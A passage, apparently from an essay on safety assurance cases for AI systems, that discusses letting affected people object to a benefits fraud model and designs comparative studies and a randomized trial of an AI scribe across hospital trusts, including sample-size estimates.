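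Access to an assurance case should include a plain summary, a way to object, and a duty on someone to answer objections. A family whose benefit payments have stopped could then point out that the fraud model treats irregular wages as hidden income. The agency would have to record the objection as a defeater (a reason to doubt the case's argument) and either answer it or change the model.

### A study that could show an effect

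Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use interviews, surveys and observation to find out whether engineers better understood how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional braking software but prevents some events when software steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, assurance cases would be more useful for AI than for the older systems for which engineers developed them.

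Comparative studies are difficult because no company will build the same aircraft three times. Habli and colleagues accept that such a study would be expensive, and regard close observation of real projects as more practical. Hospitals are easier to study because many install the same product, and each is supposed to write its own safety case.

If 60 trusts were about to introduce the same AI scribe, researchers could randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would follow its usual practice. The second would get 20 extra days of staff time for testing and hazard analysis. The third would get the same extra time to prepare an assurance case, which an outside reviewer could reject. Without the second group, a good result might show only that extra work helps.

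The researchers would compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, and the people checking the notes would not know which group each trust was in. Incident reports would be a misleading measure because a trust that takes safety more seriously may report more incidents. If 2% of signed notes normally contain a serious error, the researchers would need about 7,300 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.4%. The true number would be higher because notes from the same trust tend to resemble one another.

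Injuries would be a better measure than errors, but they are too rare. If one consultation in 100,000 led to an injury, detecting the same 30% reduction would take about 15 million consultations in each group. The researchers could instead follow up each serious error to see whether it changed the patient's treatment.

They should also record how many hazards each trust fixed before launch because of its assurance case, how many launches reviewers refused, and how long the delays lasted. If errors fell but no trust had changed anything because of its case, something else would probably be responsible. If reviewers refused half the launches and errors hardly fell, patients and staff would have faced delays for little benefit.

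A benefits agency could run the same kind of trial with a fraud model in its regional offices and count wrongly stopped payments in a random sample of decisions. Because wrongly stopped payments can be common, this trial would need a far smaller sample than one that counted rare injuries. If the reviewer rejected an office's assurance case, the office would keep using its old checks, and the researchers would count its mistakes too.
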